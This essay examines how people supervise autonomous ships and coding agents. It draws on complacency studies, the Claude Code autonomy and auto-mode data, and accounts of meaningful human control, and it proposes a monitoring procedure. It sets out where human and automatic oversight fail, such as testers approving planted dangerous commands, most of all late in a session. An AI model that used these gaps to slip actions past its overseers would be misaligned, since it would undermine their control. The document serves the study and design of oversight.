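At sea, supervisors' reactions to a failure depend heavily on what they can see and how much time they have. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025), which covers 100 studies of autonomous ships, describes a simulator exercise in which a remote operator had to avoid another vessel. With radar and a camera, the operator slowed down before turning sharply, which was safer than the manoeuvre chosen with radar alone. The operator said a full view from the bridge would have allowed an earlier assessment. This was a demonstration rather than a large experiment, but it suggests that poor decisions may come from a poor view as well as from misplaced trust.

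*Foundation models on the bridge* (2025) cites a 2024 study by Veitch and colleagues, which found that conditions such as the time available materially affected how well people took over a ship. People did worse without a decision-support system. One proposal would have a single operator supervise six ships in quiet waters, spending ten minutes an hour on each. If a fault appeared just after she moved on to the next ship, a vessel sailing at 15 knots would cover more than 12 miles before she looked at it again. The review of 100 studies warns that even one uncrewed ship is hard to supervise with current screens.

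Palbar Misas has run 20-minute exercises on a full bridge simulator in which a ship's satellite position drifts while the ship is in a traffic lane, much as the *Royal Majesty*'s did. Exercises this short can test whether alert navigators notice a drift, but the crew of the *Royal Majesty* had more than a day for their attention to lapse.

Psychologists call a lack of vigilance towards a usually reliable system *complacency*. In a 1993 experiment that the NTSB cites, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had people carry out two tasks in a flight simulator by hand while automation watched the engine gauges. The automation was equally reliable throughout for some participants and alternated between more and less reliable periods for others. The first group caught about 33 per cent of the automation's failures and the second about 82 per cent. People performed much better when they only had to monitor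 the gauges, so the problem seems to come from combining steady automation with other work, as ships' officers usually have to do.

People can also follow a machine they have just seen fail. In 2016, Robinette and colleagues published an experiment in which a robot led 26 people, one at a time, to a meeting room. For half of them, it navigated badly on the way. The researchers then filled the corridor with artificial smoke and set off a fire alarm, and the robot offered to lead each participant out. All 26 followed it, although they could have left by the door they came in through. The participants may have assumed that a university would not put them in danger, or that the builders of an emergency robot knew the building better than they did. Even so, the robot's earlier mistakes do not seem to have affected whether they followed it.

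Other experiments have found the opposite reaction. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey reported in 2015 that people who had watched an algorithm make forecasts were less willing to bet on it than people who had not. Many preferred a human forecaster even after seeing the algorithm do better. One difference is that these participants could easily choose the human and had time to think, while Robinette's had to leave a smoky building with a guide in front of them.

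An operator may trust a system too little after a failure on a quiet afternoon and too much in an emergency. Her company can't assume that she generally overtrusts or undertrusts it, and should test her under the conditions in which she works.

### How people supervise coding agents

Coding agents provide far more data on supervision than ships do. A coding agent writes software and runs commands on a user's computer, and it can ask for permission before each action. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports Anthropic's study of how people use its agent, Claude Code. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it act without any approval in about 20 per cent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40 per cent.

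Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. People with about ten sessions interrupted it in 5 per cent of turns, while more experienced users did so in about 9 per cent. A turn is the stretch of work between one instruction and the next stop. Anthropic concludes that as people gain experience, they move from approving every step to intervening when something needs attention.

That is plausible, but it doesn't show that experienced users' trust matches what the agent can do. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32 per cent of interruptions), and another 17 per cent of interruptions came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some users stopped it because they already had what they needed. Nobody counted the mistakes that users failed to interrupt. People who stay for 750 sessions may also differ from those who give up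 after ten, and some of the change may come from users adjusting a default that asked for approval every time.

Data from Anthropic's own employees are slightly better evidence that trust tracked the agent's ability. Between August and December 2025, the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Employees could have intervened less because they saw that the agent had improved, or because they had grown complacent during the same period.

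In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reported an experiment that counted missed mistakes. A research firm paid 1,053 professional testers to work with the agent in a test environment. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if the tester approved it. Testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the evaluation was about. Only 143 of them, or 13.6 per cent, refused the command. Testers caught about 17 per cent of these commands early in a session but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

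An automatic program that checks each command caught 937 of the same 1,053 dangerous commands, including 800 that the testers approved. The testers caught only 6 of the 116 that the program missed, or about 5 per cent, which is even lower than their overall rate. Adding their review to the program's would have raised the share caught only from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent.

These figures come from a company explaining why it made the automatic check the default, and a fair comparison of the two methods would also count the safe commands each one stopped. The testers were also not protecting their own work, but that doesn't easily explain the drop from 17 to 5 per cent, because they had just as little at stake early in the session.

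In ordinary use, people approve 97 per cent of the agent's permission requests but reject 39 per cent of the longer plans it presents for approval. The high approval rate proves little by itself, since a careful user would approve as many if 97 per cent of the commands were safe. People probably reject many of the plans because they have changed their minds rather than because they have caught a mistake. Still, the difference suggests that people think harder about a few large decisions than about hundreds of small ones. A ship's operator might likewise review the plan for the next hour more carefully than each change of course.

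*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) distinguishes three ways of overseeing agents: auditing their work afterwards, monitoring it in real time and steering it. The experiment is evidence against having people approve actions one by one, which is one form of real-time monitoring. It isn't evidence against auditing, which someone can do when fresh and on a sample small enough to examine properly.

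### Whether a supervisor can trust and still watch

If a mother lends her son the car and then follows him all evening in another one, it seems odd to say that she trusts him. But an operator who never checks a system can't find out that it has got worse, so she can't adjust her trust to match. Well-founded trust would then require monitoring, even though monitoring seems to displace trust.

J. Adam Carter's two-level account offers a way around this. The operator can watch the visibility and the state of the camera lens without working out every manoeuvre herself, much as Oskar checked the forecast before he sent his ship to sea. She is then monitoring the conditions for trust more than the system's behaviour.

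But some faults show only in what the system does. When the *Royal Majesty* ran aground, the weather was clear and the sea calm, so an officer who had checked only those conditions would have found nothing wrong. Carter allows a trustor to ignore negligible risks, but the officers probably thought the risk of a silent GPS failure was negligible, and they were wrong. The operator therefore has to check the system's conduct at least often enough to learn which risks she can ignore.

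C. Thi Nguyen describes trusting something as no longer questioning it. This account still allows such checks if the operator makes them at separate times from when she trusts the system. She can test it on some nights and rely on it without testing on others, as Tom tested his submarine before each mission. She can also question one part of the system while trusting another. On a night with spray in the air, she might watch closely for boats the camera has missed, but not question whether the planner applies the collision rules correctly.

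Nguyen's account also explains why this is difficult. Once people have settled a question, they tend to leave it settled and explain away evidence that should reopen it. The second officer did this when he suggested that the radar had failed to pick up the buoy. An operator who waits until she feels doubt may wait too long, so she should decide beforehand which events will make her check, even if she feels no doubt.

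On this view, an operator can trust the system and still have reason to check it. Suppose she is confident that it causes a collision in only one encounter in 10,000, and that a collision costs 10 million dollars. The average loss is then 1,000 dollars per encounter. A check that prevented one collision in ten would save an average of 100 dollars per encounter, so it would be worth making if it cost 20. She can make the check and still be confident that any given encounter will go well. If full trust would leave her no reason to check, she is better off with slightly less than full trust.

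### The limits of human control at sea

Albrecht, Braun and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Limits of Meaningful Human Control of AI in the Maritime Domain* that putting a person in charge of an unreliable system, a common response to the problem, cannot work everywhere at sea. They hold that control is meaningful only if the operator is significantly involved in the system's decisions and has the expertise to evaluate them.

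They distinguish three arrangements. A human *in* the loop can intervene in every decision, and a human *on* the loop monitors the system as it works. A human *in command* only decides when and how to use it. The prospective operator who said that sending the submarine MUM out of range was his own decision would be in command. Albrecht and colleagues think this falls short of meaningful control, because nobody controls what the submarine decides after launch.

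Even a person who approves every decision may have no meaningful control. *Rubber stamping* means accepting decisions without the skill or time to assess them. Albrecht and colleagues compare it to pressing a button every time a light comes on. An expert with enough time may still show *automation bias*, giving a machine's output too much weight relative to her own judgement. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) adds that supervising a reliable system for a long time dulls attention until oversight becomes a formality.

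The sea adds physical obstacles. Ships have limited bandwidth, and remote operators can't feel a change in the hull's vibration or hear an odd noise from the engine. Radio waves hardly penetrate water, and cables limit a submarine's range. Sound travels at only about 1.5 kilometres a second in seawater, so a question takes 10 seconds to reach a submarine 15 kilometres away, and the answer takes another 10.

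Albrecht and colleagues conclude that putting a human back into the loop of a highly autonomous system has drawbacks. If the system waits for a person to consider each decision, it loses much of its speed and may have to stay within communication range. If it doesn't wait, the person's control becomes nominal. Where responsibility matters most, as with weapons, they recommend decision-support tools or human-machine teams. Elsewhere, they accept less human control if developers can demonstrate that the system is safe enough.

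Ocean Autonomy Cluster's *Why meaningful human control matters more as AI and autonomy advance* is more hopeful. It cites the airliner that landed on the Hudson River in 2009 after birds had disabled both engines. The pilots had only minutes to act, but years of work on cockpit design, training and crew cooperation had prepared them, so people can prepare for control well before they need it. But those pilots were aboard and flew regularly. A remote operator who hasn't steered a ship for five years has a worse view, less practice and possibly less time.

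UiT's *The IMO MASS Code, Flag-State Duties and the Architecture of Control* takes the position, compatible with both views, that the operator must be able to evaluate the system's output, understand the system's limits and override it when necessary. A company can test whether she can do this by measuring how many wrong manoeuvres she stops and what happens when she steps in.

The results might show that the ship would be slightly safer without the operator. Suppose the system alone would cause one collision in 10,000 encounters, and she prevents 14 per cent of those collisions, about the rate at which the testers caught dangerous commands. Ship operators may do much better, but at that rate she prevents 0.14 collisions per 10,000 encounters. If she also interrupts one correct manoeuvre in 1,000, and 2 per cent of those interruptions end in a collision, she causes 0.2 collisions per 10,000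 encounters.

She could be more useful if the ship gave her more time, for instance by slowing down early when its sensors disagree. *Human-controllable AI* suggests limiting the speed or scope of a system's decisions to match what its supervisors can manage. Slowing down works on the North Sea, but not under the ice, where the operator can't intervene however slowly the submarine goes.

Albrecht and colleagues call meaningful human control the only mechanism so far that really deals with responsibility gaps. This may be true of responsibility for a particular manoeuvre. But someone who launches a submarine without reading its test reports is responsible for launching it, even if she can't control what it does afterwards. We can also hold her responsible for having no plan to check whether the submarine has got worse since its last mission.

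### A procedure for the operator ashore

The operator ashore could use the following procedure for her collision-avoidance system. The figures, like those in her specification, are invented, and she would need to settle on them before she had a reason to skew them.

She keeps sending the fisherman out on random nights and keeps separate counts for a clean lens and a salty one. For the clean lens, she withdraws her trust if the system misses two or more boats in any set of ten. If the system still detects 98 per cent of boats, a set of ten will wrongly trigger this rule less than 2 per cent of the time. If its detection rate has fallen to 60 per cent, a set will trigger the rule 95 per cent of the time.

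The same rule would catch a fall to 90 per cent only about a quarter of the time. To notice smaller declines, she also counts misses over 100 boats, with a limit of six. This catches a fall to 90 per cent about 94 per cent of the time, with hardly any more false alarms. The longer count takes much more time, so she needs both rules.

Once an hour, the operator compares what the system shows with a source that doesn't share its sensors or software, such as a coastal radar where one covers the route. A second display that takes its data from the same system doesn't count as an independent check.

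The company also samples her own decisions. Late in a long simulator session, it shows her some wrong manoeuvres among many right ones, without telling her which encounters are tests. It records how many of each she accepts and asks her to rate her trust before and after.

Certain events then reopen the question of whether to trust the system, even if she feels as confident as ever:

- The manufacturer updates the software, or someone replaces or moves a sensor, an antenna or a cable.
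- The ship takes a new route or meets weather or traffic that its record hardly covers.
- The company gives her more ships to supervise, or she has not steered a ship for several months.
- Another ship with the same software has an accident or a near miss.
- Something she expected to see doesn't appear, or somebody reports something that the system doesn't show.

When an operator reopens the question of whether her trust in a system is well-founded, she can keep the evidence that still applies. After an update to her ship's detection software, she needs new tests with wooden boats but can keep most of her evidence about the rudder. If a fishing crew radios that they are ahead of her ship and her screen shows empty water, she has to look for them immediately.

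An operator withdraws trust only from the functions that the evidence concerns, unless she can't tell how far the problem extends. If the system misses too many wooden boats, an officer steers wherever fishing boats work, but the operator can still trust the system to avoid tankers in mid-ocean. If the system can't detect whether it is within its operating conditions, it should not steer anywhere without an officer until someone finds out why. The operator needs an officer available before this happens, because without an alternative she will be tempted to explain away the evidence. With a submarine that travels under ice, she can withdraw trust only between missions, so the limits she applies before launch have to be stricter.

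If the ship comes too close to another vessel once in 6,000 encounters, the 95 per cent upper bound on its failure rate is about 8 in 10,000, up from 5 in 10,000 with no failures. If failures occur at random, this is a reason to trust the ship slightly less. But if the same fault could recur in the next encounter, the average rate hardly matters, and an officer should steer until engineers have found the cause.

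Ten nights without a failure are a poor reason to restore trust, because a fault that appears one night in fifty has an 82 per cent chance of not appearing in that time. The operator should wait until the engineers can reproduce the failure and show that their repair prevents it, and until the repaired system passes the same tests with boats as before.

The officers of the *Royal Majesty* could have followed a much shorter procedure, comparing the GPS and Loran-C positions every hour and calling the captain whenever the two differed by more than two miles. On that route, they expected the positions to agree to within about a mile. The ship drifted off its track by about half a mile an hour, so they would probably have discovered the problem on the first evening, a full day before they reached the shoal.
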